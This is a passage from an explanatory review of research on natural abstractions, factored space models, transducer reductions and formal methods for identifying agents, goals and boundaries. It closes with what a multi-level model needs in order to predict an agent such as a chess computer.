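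When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear translations, the match to the largest model improved as the model learned the task and became nearly perfect only at the end of training. This suggests that linear translations reveal something about the model, but Sutter and colleagues admit they can't justify this formally. Some networks also store information non-linearly, which a linear translation would miss. The dilemma in the paper's title is that simple translations may overlook real structure, while unrestricted ones find structure whether or not it is real.

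Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They even grant that such a network implements the algorithm, because the translation shows how to control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they don't think every true claim of this kind is explanatory. They argue that people who ask how a system works usually want to predict what it will do in cases they haven't seen, or after further learning. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of shapes or faces show the same relation. If she has a general idea of sameness, she should also succeed with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. A translation fitted to the shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this.

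One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports the reply. The complicated translation failed when the names in the test sentences were different from those used to fit it. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found by linear translation helped predict how a model would handle new versions of a task, such as one with a price in an unfamiliar currency.

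The reply gives a reasonable test for any particular translation, but no general rule for which translations to allow. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to vary with the kind of system and the task. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about Alice and Bob has a similar gap, because it guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't limit how complex it can be. Even where the theorem applies, anyone who claims to have found Alice's concept in Bob's mind should check that the translation still works in situations that weren't used to construct it.

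### Factored space models

Causal models are usually graphs with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Graphs work well when all the variables belong to one level, but poorly when some variables summarize others. If a graph contains LDL cholesterol, HDL cholesterol and their total, the total and the LDL level together determine the HDL level exactly. The usual rules for reading a graph don't reveal this arithmetic relationship because they use only the arrows.

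Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, developed factored space models with colleagues to handle variables at all levels together. A factored space model starts with a list of factors, which are basic quantities that vary independently. Every possible world is one combination of their values, and every other variable, high-level or low-level, is a function of the factors. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors from which it can always be computed. If diet alone determines a person's LDL and exercise alone determines their HDL, the history of LDL contains only diet, and the history of total cholesterol contains both diet and exercise.

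Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to statistical independence under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent. In the example, LDL and HDL are structurally independent, but LDL and the total are not. The theorem also covers structural independence given a third variable, which has the same role here as conditional independence in a causal graph.

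The definition distinguishes structural independence from coincidental independence. Suppose two coin tosses are the factors, and a third variable records whether they came up the same. If both coins are fair, this variable is independent of the first toss. But its history includes the first toss, so the independence isn't structural, and it disappears if the second coin is biased. If the second coin has a 60% chance of heads, the tosses match 60% of the time when the first is heads and 40% of the time when it is tails.

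In the earlier example of two particles that both land near a point on the left or the right, the centre of mass and the separation were independent, so there was no natural latent between them. If the factors are the side and the two particles' errors, both variables have both errors in their histories. They were independent only because the errors were normally distributed with the same variance. If one particle became less accurate than the other, the centre of mass and the separation would be correlated.

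Factored space models can therefore give a reason to prefer one description to another, but only if the factors are already known. As long as the errors stay equally large, a physicist could just as well treat their average and difference as the basic quantities. Changing the accuracy for one particle alone would show which description is better. Factored space models provide a common language for the levels, but other principles have to determine which of the countless functions of the factors are worth using as high-level variables.

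### Do accurate models share a structure?

The results so far concern two given models, but the natural abstraction hypothesis also needs different minds to arrive at related models. In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) studies whether agents that make nearly the same predictions must have similar models. A transducer is a model with hidden states that receives actions and produces observations. The owner's model of the cat becomes a transducer if she can open or shut the window and hears a bell whenever the cat comes in. A transducer's interface is all its predictions, meaning the probability of every sequence of observations given every sequence of actions.

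A reduction maps the states of one transducer onto those of a simpler one, so that both give the same probabilities for the next state and observation. It is lumpability with actions and observations added. In an ε-reduction, these probabilities and the starting probabilities may each differ by up to ε for any event. With the widened window, for example, the owner can use a two-state model in which a cat indoors has a 0.7 chance of being indoors an hour later. The true chance is 0.8 or 0.6, so ε is 0.1. Errors add up along a series of reductions. If one model reduces to a second with an error of 0.1, and the second to a third with an error of 0.05, the first reduces to the third with an error of at most 0.15.

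Small errors per step can still become large over time. A coin with a 51% chance of heads is hard to distinguish from a fair one in ten tosses, but after a hundred thousand tosses the numbers of heads will almost certainly tell them apart. Cifuentes therefore also measures the distance between interfaces with a discount γ, between 0 and 1, which gives less weight to longer sequences. An ε-reduction then changes the interface by at most

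ε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01 per step, the bound is 1, while the greatest possible distance is 9. High-level models with small errors are therefore reliable for someone who cares mainly about the near future.

Cifuentes then asks whether all the transducers with nearly the same interface reduce to a common one. The answer depends on the kind of transducer:

| Kind of transducer | Result | Main conditions |
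|---|---|---|
| Standard | Some interfaces have no common reduction, even with large errors | None |
| Linear | The smallest transducers for nearby interfaces nearly reduce to a common one | The interface needs only finitely many dimensions, and the others are close enough to it |
| Predictive | All transducers for nearby interfaces nearly reduce to a common one | The predictions stay close after every possible history, however rare |

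Cifuentes proves that, for one simple interface, no standard transducer with that interface can serve as a common reduction for all the others, whatever error below 1 is allowed. Considering nearby interfaces as well doesn't help. The two mice that agree about every rustle and alarm call but explain them differently are a similar case.

A linear transducer represents its state as a vector, and its internal quantities, unlike probabilities, may be negative. All the smallest linear transducers for one interface are the same up to a change of coordinates. Cifuentes shows that this holds approximately when two interfaces differ slightly. If an interface differs from the original by at most ε, and ε is small enough, its smallest linear transducer reduces to that of the original with an error of at most 2Γε. Γ depends on the original interface and may be large, which would make the guarantee weak.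 The result covers only the smallest transducers, because Cifuentes found no uniform bound for larger ones under the theorem's measure of distance.

A predictive transducer's hidden state contains no information about the future beyond what its past actions and observations reveal. Every interface has a smallest predictive transducer, with one state for each group of histories that lead to the same predictions. But this transducer can change abruptly when the interface changes slightly. Suppose a machine has a one-in-a-million chance of showing a warning light when it is switched on, and prints only zeros after the warning. Another machine is identical except that it prints only ones after the warning. Their interfaces are almost the same, but each machine has a state that behaves very differently from every state of the other. Cifuentes avoids this problem by measuring the difference between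 two interfaces as the largest difference between their predictions after any possible history. If this is at most ε, and ε is less than half the smallest difference between any two states of the original transducer, then every predictive transducer for the new interface has an ε-reduction to the original transducer.

These theorems give the natural abstraction hypothesis some support. Unlike the theorem about Alice and Bob, they allow the agents' predictions to differ slightly, and they deal with actions and change over time. But they assume that minds use linear or predictive transducers and, in the linear case, that these are the smallest possible. Cifuentes cites experiments that found predictive states inside neural networks, but knows of none that found linear transducers. The linear result also doesn't address discreteness. Since the transducers match only up to a change of coordinates,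 one agent may track a gear's speed and temperature while another tracks two mixtures of them.

The agents must also have the same possible actions and observations, and their models must keep everything that affects the predictions. Emmy is too small to hold such a model of the world, but she and her neighbour could each hold one for a narrower question, such as whether the cat will be indoors. The theorems would then apply to their answers, but they don't explain why Emmy and her neighbour would choose the same question.

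## How can an agent be picked out of a low-level description?

Cifuentes's theorems start from a list of actions and observations, so somebody has already decided where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. A low-level description includes no such list. Emmy can see that her neighbour is an agent, but the equations for the atoms don't distinguish the neighbour's from the shopping bag's, and they contain no terms for apples or wanting.

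Wentworth encountered this problem in biology. If someone drops a sugar cube into a dish of *E. coli*, the bacteria soon gather around it. In the simplified account he gave Filan, each bacterium has sensor molecules on its surface. It attaches phosphate groups to them when they touch sugar, and removes the groups at a steady rate. If the sugar concentration stays the same, a slower adjustment returns the number of phosphate groups to its usual level, so the number shows whether the concentration is rising or falling. The bacterium keeps swimming while the concentration rises, but stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction when the concentration falls.

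Biologists describe living systems as gathering information, keeping an internal model and making decisions to reach a goal. But their equations contain only chemical dynamics, with an occasional feedback loop. Wentworth wants a procedure that takes such equations and returns the goal and the model. He argues that the biologists' intuition must come from some feature of the system, which mathematics should be able to capture. A good procedure should also find no goal in systems that lack one, such as a rock.

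### The intentional stance

For Daniel Dennett, an agent is anything whose behaviour an observer can predict well and efficiently by taking the intentional stance, which means assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. An observer can instead take the physical stance and predict the thing's behaviour from its physical make-up.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that such predictions can track real patterns. On his account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of it. One of his examples is the Game of Life, where an observer can predict thousands of cells by tracking a few moving shapes. Someone could build a chess computer out of such shapes. An observer who assumed that it wanted to win could then predict its moves, though not perfectly, without calculating what any cell would do.

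The weakness is that efficiency depends on the observer's abilities and on which errors the observer will accept. Dennett granted that two people could find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no further fact about who was right. He also gave no way to calculate how much attributing a goal improves prediction.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) treats the two stances as competing hypotheses about a system. The device hypothesis is that a rule maps the system's inputs directly to outputs, and the agent hypothesis is that the system has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. A falling stone is better described as a device, because a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go, is better described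 as an agent, because its goal is simply to win, while describing it as a device takes an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

If both hypotheses are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. The possible devices chose each move from the previous move and whatever was directly in front of the triangle. Their results correspond to these odds:

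| Path of the triangle | Odds |
|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Over 200 million to one for a device |
| Straight to a balloon | About 940 to one for an agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | About 100,000 to one for an agent |
| Random for 100 steps | About 12 to one for a device |

The inefficient path is stronger evidence of agency than the efficient one because it leads to a hard-to-reach balloon, and the simple devices can't easily explain that.

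The result depends heavily on which kinds of agent the observer considers. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to a different one. The odds were about a trillion to one in favour of a device when Orseau and colleagues assumed that agents never change their goals, but hundreds of trillions to one in favour of an agent when they allowed occasional changes.

They also depend on how the observer treats computing time. Suppose the observer considers every possible program as a device and gives shorter programs more weight, however long they take to run. A program that contains a planner and a goal is then a device too. An agent's description can be shorter than the best device's by at most roughly the length of the planner, so no amount of evidence can favour the agent beyond that limit. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest also penalising devices for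 computing time. But if agents aren't penalised for the time they spend planning, everything may look like an agent, so they suggest an extra penalty on goals to compensate. The right penalty depends on the observer, as Dennett's account suggests.

A toy bacterium that can only swim towards sugar or away from it shows a further problem. After a step towards the sugar, it continues nine times in ten and otherwise tumbles. After a step away, it always tumbles. Each tumble is equally likely to leave it facing either way. In the long run, 91% of its steps are towards the sugar. An observer who knows only that it usually moves towards sugar has 0.44 bits of uncertainty about each step, while one who knows the rule has 0.35. After 100 steps, the odds are about 450 to one in favour of describing the bacterium as a device that follows this rule, rather than as something that usually moves towards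 sugar.

But both observers predict that the bacterium will end up near the sugar, which is what the biologists wanted to know. The comparison favours the device because it scores every step, including the random tumbles. A goal is a high-level variable, useful largely because it lets an observer ignore such details. A fairer comparison would score only the predictions the observer needs, but then the observer's interests would help determine what counts as an agent.

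### Discovering agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper objects that a method based only on what a system actually does could mistake a rock for an agent trying to stop water, if the rock happened to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock doesn't meet the paper's definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

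Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but ice on the floor makes it slip the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. The mouse should switch to choosing left if it has a chance to learn of either of two changes: an experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, or the ice sends the mouse the wrong way three times in four.

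Kenton and colleagues represent this with two kinds of variable. Object-level variables describe a single trial: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which describes the rule that produces it. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, and the mechanism for the position is the slipperiness of the ice. Their algorithm finds the causal links by changing one variable at a time while holding the others fixed, then identifies decisions and goals with two further tests:

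- A variable is a decision if its mechanism responds to changes elsewhere, but stops responding once the variable has no effects.
- A variable is a goal if a decision responds to its mechanism even when the variable itself has no further effects.

Getting the cheese passes the test for a goal, but the mouse's position does not. If getting the cheese no longer depended on its position, the mouse would have no reason to respond to the ice. Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the right decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that every agent behaves optimally after every intervention.

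Under their definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. *E. coli* is probably similar. It reaches sugar wherever an experimenter puts it, but it follows the same rule each time. If the sugar came with a poison that the bacterium couldn't sense, it would presumably keep swimming towards the sugar, while natural selection would gradually favour bacteria that stayed away.

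A researcher also has to choose the algorithm's variables. If the researcher records the mouse's position but leaves out the cheese, the algorithm will identify the position as the goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the algorithm finds an agent in one model of the mouse but none in another that is essentially the same but has no mechanism variables. The paper replaces the yes-or-no test with a continuous measure of how well one can predict behaviour by assuming a goal.

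The objection about mechanisms is fundamental because a complete low-level model needs no changing policies. If the model includes the mouse's memory, one fixed rule determines each choice from what the mouse sees and remembers. The policy seems to change only when the researcher leaves out the memory and summarises its effects as a new policy. So researchers can use the definition to identify an agent only in a description that already separates slow changes, such as learning, from the fast events of a single trial.

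### Boundaries

Both methods also assume somebody has already identified the system to test. One way to find it is to look for a Markov blanket. For *E. coli*, the obvious candidate is the cell's outer surface, which should screen off the chemistry inside from the rest of the dish.

Andrew Critch has tried to define the boundaries of living things. He divides a boundary into a passive part, through which the outside affects the inside, and an active part, through which the inside affects the outside. In the bacterium, the sugar sensors belong to the passive part and the swimming motors to the active part. Critch also requires that the boundary and the inside together make decisions that keep this arrangement going. His examples include cells, fenced yards and countries.

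Without the last requirement, blankets are too common to pick out agents. Even a cube of pond water has one, because nothing outside the cube can affect the inside without passing through its faces. The requirement rules out the cube, but it uses the idea of a decision, which is part of what we wanted to find. Blankets can also be hard to follow over time. A bacterium, for example, moves and replaces its molecules.

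A better criterion might be that much more happens inside the boundary than crosses it. The membrane meets this criterion better than the faces of the cube of water because it blocks most molecules, while they let everything through. This is close to what Wentworth means by a module, a part whose components interact strongly with each other and weakly with their surroundings. But he told Filan that researchers had no good way to measure how much information flows between parts, and that the usual measures of modularity in networks were makeshift.

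### Does agency depend on the frame?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent always depends on choices the observer makes, which they call a reference frame. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that applying each of these four conditions requires the observer to make a choice.

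Where we draw the boundary between an agent and its surroundings can depend on the activity. In the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, we might count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. To decide whether something is the source of its actions, we have to choose causal variables, as in the example of the mouse. Goals are even less constrained. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can count as having the goal of doing so, and any behaviour would satisfy a system that is indifferent to everything. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

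Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and offer neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof. They show convincingly that the conditions leave room for choice, but it doesn't follow that the choices are arbitrary, as they claim. A car's speed also depends on a frame, but drivers measure it relative to the road because most of what they might hit is standing still relative to it, and anyone who prefers another frame can convert the figure. Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might choose frames for their predictive power, and leave the comparison of such principles to future work.

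The natural abstraction hypothesis could offer something for each choice:

| Condition | What the observer must choose | What natural abstractions could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | What counts as inside | Surfaces that little information crosses |
| Source of action | Which causal variables to use | High-level variables with closed dynamics, such as sugar concentration |
| Goal | Which goals count as meaningful | A latent that explains what separate episodes have in common |
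| Adaptation | Which changes in behaviour count | Gaps between fast and slow processes |

Differences in timescale are the most promising way to pick out an agent. In *E. coli*, swimming and tumbling are much faster than the evolution of new genes. An observer who watches one bacterium for an hour can treat its genes as fixed, and one who studies thousands of generations can treat them as adapting. Few sensible descriptions fall between these two, so observers with different purposes should still choose from the same short list. The timescales are less clearly separated in animals that learn throughout their lives.

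Closed dynamics can also rule out many bad variables, but they don't show which variables an experimenter can change independently, which the algorithm for discovering agents needs to know. Even with a perfect theory of boundaries, a boundary around the person and a boundary around the person with the stick might both satisfy it. Natural abstractions are therefore more likely to provide several good frames than a single correct one. That would still be useful, because Emmy and her neighbour could each work out which frame the other was using.

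### When several agents count as one

The number of agents can depend on the frame as well. Jørgensen and colleagues ask when a group of agents counts as a single agent, partly because they worry that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has on its own. They call something an agent if it responds rationally to some utility function in every situation the model allows. Since everything responds rationally to a constant utility function, they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two situations. A group counts as one agent if replacing it with a single agent gives a high-level model that is a causal abstraction of the detailed model.

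Their worked example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and aims only to predict accurately. The actor chooses whichever action has the highest prediction, so neither component aims at the reward itself.

Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and two resulting states, "good" and "bad". Action A leads to the good state with probability 0.2 and action B with probability 0.7. The system receives a reward with probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad one. An accurate critic predicts

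- 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for action A
- 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for action B

so the actor chooses B. If an experimenter swaps the rewards for the two states, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor chooses A. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choice in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the match holds for all settings of these probabilities, so the single-agent model is a valid abstraction of the pair. Kenton and colleagues had suggested this model but had not justified it.

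The abstraction covers only interventions that the single-agent model can represent. If someone sabotages the critic so that it always gives action A the higher prediction, the pair will keep choosing A even when B brings more reward. The single-agent model can't represent the sabotage because it has no variable for the critic. Similarly, if Emmy models a family as one shopper, she can't represent one of its members falling ill.

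A shared goal isn't enough to make a group one agent. Suppose two people want to meet at one of two cafés, and each chooses where to go. Both get 1 point if they meet at the first café, 2 if they meet at the second and nothing if they miss each other. A single agent controlling both people would always choose the second café. But if each expects the other at the first, neither gains by going to the second alone, so they may keep meeting at the first. If each instead assumes that the other will adjust to their choice, both go to the second café, and the pair counts as one agent.

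Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much each country could pollute. When the median vote decided, a model that treated each country as one agent predicted the effects of changes in citizens' preferences with 89% less error than a baseline that assumed nothing changed. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the model had 9% more error than the baseline. So whether a country behaves like an agent can depend on how it makes decisions.

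Markets are a harder case. Wentworth expected a financial market to behave as though it had a single utility function, because nobody can reliably extract money from it. But he found that which trades a market will accept also depends on how it reached its current state. Suppose a market holds 150 shares each of Apple and Google. Some traders keep three-quarters of their wealth in Apple, and the others keep three-quarters in Google. If the two groups are equally rich, one Apple share trades for one Google share. If earlier trades have left the Apple enthusiasts with five-sixths of the wealth, one Apple share trades for two Google shares. The market's total holdings are the same in both cases, so no single utility function over those holdings can explain both prices. An observer who also tracks each group's wealth can still predict the prices, but the market then looks less like one agent.

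Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a high-level variable can't be a non-trivial agent if the parts that make it up all follow rules that never change and the high-level model keeps every detail of what those parts respond to. This fits the earlier point about the mouse's memory. But abstractions are meant to discard detail, so most of them fail the second condition, and the result rarely applies to the cases that matter here.

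### Is a goal a natural latent?

If goals are natural abstractions, we should be able to infer the same goal from separate episodes of behaviour. Suppose half the mice prefer cheese and half prefer nuts. On each run, an experimenter puts the two foods in random places where the mouse can see them, and the mouse reaches its favourite three times in four because of the ice. An episode consists of one or more runs by the same mouse. The observables are the results of two episodes, and the candidate latent is the mouse's favourite food during the first.

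| Situation | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error, first episode (bits) | Redundancy error, second episode (bits) | Total error of a constant (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run per episode | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 25 runs per episode | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 25 runs, and one mouse in ten changes its preference between episodes | 0 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 25 runs, and every mouse also has a lasting habit | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.97 |

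With 25 runs per episode, the goal is an excellent natural latent. Either episode nearly always reveals the goal, and once the goal is known, one episode doesn't help predict the other. With only one run per episode, each result reveals so little about the goal that a constant is a better natural latent. The same happens in longer episodes if different goals lead to the same behaviour. For example, watching the neighbour earn money reveals little about what they will spend it on.

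If some mice change their preferences between episodes, redundancy fails. The second episode reveals the later preference, which only roughly predicts the earlier one, and the total error is barely lower than that of a constant latent. The triangle that turned towards a different balloon is a similar case. Goals are therefore better natural latents over periods in which they stay the same, and a person's fondness for apples should pass the test more easily than a brief wish for one.

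In the last row, half the mice always run close to the left wall and half close to the right, whatever their favourite food. The habit is visible in both episodes, so they still share one bit of information once the goal is known, and mediation fails. The goal and the habit together are a good natural latent, but the theory doesn't separate them. Real agents have many other lasting traits, including skills, income and mistaken beliefs. The natural latent between two of the neighbour's shopping trips would therefore include all of these as well as the neighbour's liking for apples.

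Condensation could separate some of them if the observer watched a wider range of behaviour. Suppose the experimenter also offers each mouse both foods in a bowl. The mouse's preference now affects both what it eats from the bowl and which way it runs, but its habit affects only which way it runs. Because preference and habit affect different groups of observables, condensation can give them separate latents. Beliefs are harder to separate from goals, because they usually affect behaviour together. If the experimenter hid the food, a mouse that went left might want cheese and believe the cheese was there, or want nuts and believe the nuts were there. Showing the mouse where each food is, as in the original experiment, removes this ambiguity.

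A natural latent between episodes also doesn't have to be a goal. A rock's mass explains what its separate collisions have in common, and any long enough series of them reveals it. The mouse's preference is different because the mouse turns left or right depending on where the cheese is, so it tends to reach the same food by different routes. A test for goals therefore needs variation in the surroundings as well as mediation and redundancy. *E. coli* would pass such a test if experimenters moved the sugar, even though Kenton and colleagues wouldn't count a single bacterium as an agent.

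### Is "agent" a natural abstraction?

Even if many particular goals are natural latents, "agent" might not be a natural category. It would be one only if agents had general properties that form a natural latent between them, as dogs do in Wentworth and Lorell's example. Redundancy requires that someone who had studied only bacteria could work out the properties that bacteria share with people and firms. Mediation requires that those properties account for everything that separate agents have in common.

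Mediation fails for two people, who also share a human body and perhaps a language, but this is a minor objection because condensation allows for such layers. Two poodles likewise share more than the general properties of dogs. Redundancy is the greater difficulty, because nobody has a reliable list of what all agents share. Having a utility function was a natural candidate, but the market turned out to be an exception. Wentworth hopes to prove "selection theorems", which would show what properties to expect in any system shaped by evolution or training. He expects modularity to be one of these properties, since it seems common in both organisms and neural networks, but he doesn't think researchers have the right definition of it yet.

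Borderline cases such as thermostats are less of a problem, since a cluster of similar things can have blurred edges. The main question is whether bacteria, people and firms form a cluster at all. Researchers could test this by fitting one model to the behaviour of some kinds of agent and another to that of rocks, rivers and planets, then checking whether the first needs fewer observations to learn to predict a new kind of agent. If it needed fewer only for agents closely related to those it was fitted to, "agent" would be a loose label for several separate abstractions.

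## What must a multi-level model contain to predict an agent's behaviour?

Emmy has to predict the particular agents around her whether or not "agent" is a natural category. A chess computer is a convenient first case because people understand it at every level, from voltages to strategy.

### Four levels of a chess computer

Suppose Emmy is watching the computer play chess. At the highest level, she treats it as a player that wants to win, and she can predict in a second or two that it will take an undefended queen. One level down, it is a program that scores possible future positions and picks the move leading to the best of them. If it examines 100 million positions before each move, at about a thousand instructions per position, following the program step by step means working through 100 billion instructions. Each instruction switches thousands of logic gates, so following the circuits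 takes at least a thousand times as much work, and following the voltages takes even more.

| Level | What Emmy tracks | What it predicts cheaply | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player | The position, the goal of winning and the computer's strength | Obvious captures, and who will probably win | A bug leads to moves that don't help it win |
| Program | Data and instructions | The exact move, for someone with a second computer to run it on | A hardware fault changes the data |
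| Logic circuits | Ones and zeros | The output of a small circuit | Heat pushes a voltage between the ranges for 0 and 1 |
| Voltages | Voltages at certain points | Whether a hot component still switches in time | The chip cracks |

If the chip overheats, a stored bit may change and erase a knight from the computer's record of the board. Emmy then can't explain the computer's next few moves by its goal or program, and has to look at the circuits.

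A bug causes a different kind of failure. In chess, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. Suppose this program ignores earlier positions, so when it is winning it is as likely to repeat a position as to make progress. In ordinary play, this turns a win into a draw in about one game in a hundred. But an opponent who knows about the bug can aim for repetitions and might draw half the games.

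To predict the computer in all these situations, Emmy's model needs:

- maps between levels, so that news about a circuit can change a prediction about a move
- a stated error for each level
- a signal that a level has failed, and a rule for moving down
- actions and observations that mean something at the high level, such as "knight takes pawn"
- a representation of the agent's own model, which may use different variables from hers and may be wrong
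- goals defined over high-level variables, so that they survive a change of ontology
- queries that a small reasoner can answer.

Some theory exists for each of these, but mostly in separate pieces.

### Maps, errors and actions

Mapping a lower level to a higher one is easier than the reverse. A range of voltages counts as a one, and a pattern of ones and zeros counts as a knight on a certain square. We can use causal abstraction to test whether such a map still gives the right answers when somebody intervenes.

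Mapping from the high level down to the details is harder because many patterns of voltages correspond to the same position, so the map has to give a probability distribution over those patterns. Wentworth conjectured that the details follow the most random distribution compatible with the high-level variables. This would have supplied the distribution, but he came to think the conjecture was probably false.

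Emmy also can't fill in every detail. In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis (2025) describes how people avoid doing so. To predict how a political crisis will affect a friend's job, someone might first consider the whole economy, then the friend's company, then the friend's position in it. At each step down, they ignore the other companies or positions.

The maps may also change. If the computer stores its board in a different part of its memory every time it starts, a map from particular circuits to particular squares works for only one session. Ruthenis gives the example of the glider, a shape in the Game of Life that moves across the grid, so different cells make it up at different times.

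Each level also needs a stated error. The Dovetail research group points out in *World model* that an agent usually can't be expected to have even an exact summary of the world. A definition of "model" should therefore include an error. This can be a number, as in Cifuentes's ε-reductions, or a partial ordering, which allows for two models where neither ranks above the other. For example, one account of the computer's style might work better in openings and another in endgames.

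An error rate is meaningful only if we state the circumstances it applies to. In the example, "the computer wins when it is ahead" is wrong in about one game in a hundred against ordinary opponents, but in half the games against someone who knows about the bug.

A multi-level model also needs rules for which physical movements count as which high-level actions. In a tournament, a player who deliberately touches a piece has to move it, while in an online game a player can usually pick up a piece and put it back, so the same hand movement commits the player only in the tournament. Emmy can treat "knight takes pawn" as a single action only if every physical way of doing it has the same effects on the game. This is the condition for lumpability, extended to actions. It fails when a player has two seconds left on the clock, because a player who moves slowly then loses, so Emmy has to add the clock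 to her high-level model. The theory of transducers takes the list of actions and observations as given, so it doesn't help her choose them.

### Noticing that a level has failed

Demski and Garrabrant compare being an embedded agent to having several networks of variables that describe the world with different accuracy. Limited processing power forces the agent to use the less accurate networks most of the time, and it has to decide when to switch. A contradiction between levels may show that one of them needs revision, or it may be harmless, since high-level models are only approximations.

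One way to tell the difference is to keep a rival hypothesis that the present level has failed. Suppose Emmy gives this hypothesis a probability of one in a thousand. She thinks that a sound player who is winning returns to an earlier position one time in 50, and that a faulty one does so half the time. Each repetition multiplies the odds of a fault by 25. After two repetitions the odds are still below even, but after three they are about 16 to 1, so she should look at the program.

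Emmy can test how low-level her model needs to be by running the program on a second computer. If it chooses the same strange move, the cause is probably a bug. If it doesn't, the cause is more likely the first computer's hardware. Whether the test is worth an hour of her time depends on what she has at stake. Demski and Garrabrant offer no general rule for weighing the benefit of a more detailed model against the effort it takes, and they think standard probabilistic reasoning doesn't account for the problem very well.

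A deeper difficulty with this method is that the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume realizability, meaning that the learner gives nonzero probability to the hypothesis that exactly describes the world. Emmy can't do this, because that hypothesis is too large to fit in her head.

Even without realizability, updating by Bayes' rule limits how much worse Emmy's predictions can be than those of any model she considers. If she gives a model a starting probability of 1/1,000, her predictions will never be more than log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, worse in total than that model's. So she can combine many imperfect models and do nearly as well as the best of them.

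But Demski and Garrabrant warn that without realizability her probabilities may swing back and forth forever, her estimates of latent variables may be bad, and she may get causes wrong. Suppose she considers only biases of 0.4 and 0.6 for a fair coin. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, heads could easily outnumber tails by 100, making the odds about 400 quadrillion to one in favour of 0.6. Later tosses could make her equally sure of 0.4. She would be practically certain of a false bias each time, though her forecasts would never be far off, because predicting a fair coin with a bias of 0.6 loses only 0.03 bits per toss on average.

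For predicting agents, this matters more than the forecasts do, because Emmy needs latents such as goals and beliefs mainly to predict behaviour in new circumstances. A model may predict the neighbour's usual shopping well but include the wrong goal, and the mistake will show only when the shop closes or the prices change.

### The agent's model, and Emmy's model of herself

When the buggy program repeats a position for the third time, the game is a draw, but the program still scores it as a win. Emmy needs one variable for the true state of the game and another for the program's score, because the score determines the move. The program may also use variables that she doesn't, such as a set of 64-digit binary numbers representing the board, which she would have to translate into pieces and squares. The theorem about natural latents guarantees a translation only if the program's model explains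 everything the relevant observations share.

An opponent who is also predicting her is harder to predict. Her model of the opponent has to include the opponent's model of her, which includes a model of the opponent, and so on. If each tries to simulate the other in full, neither finishes.

Wentworth proposes writing such a model as a program that refers to itself, and calculating only the parts that a question needs. He begins with causal models that can use other models as components. To model a circuit that adds two 32-digit binary numbers, he describes one kind of logic gate, builds a one-digit adder from copies of it, then links 32 copies of the adder. A model can also use a changed copy of itself. A model of the factorial of n multiplies n by the answer from a copy of itself with n − 1, and stops at zero. These few lines define an unlimited number of nested copies, but calculating the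 factorial of 4 uses only five of them.

Emmy's model of the world can contain a reference to itself in the same way, instead of a full copy. A reader asked Wentworth why Emmy couldn't treat herself as a black box. Wentworth replied that she would still need to know how her outputs depend on her inputs, and that she should be able to learn from something like a scan of her own brain.

Whether we can find an answer to a question depends on how much the deeper copies matter. Suppose two shops each charge £10 plus half of what they expect the other to charge. Starting from a guess of zero, successive levels of nesting give £10, £15, £17.50 and £18.75, approaching £20, so a few levels are enough. In rock-paper-scissors, rock leads to paper, paper to scissors and scissors back to rock, so the answer keeps changing however many levels we add. Wentworth expects game theory to show how to answer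 a whole class of such questions efficiently, but he doesn't know how to set up a calculation that is both correct and sure to stop.

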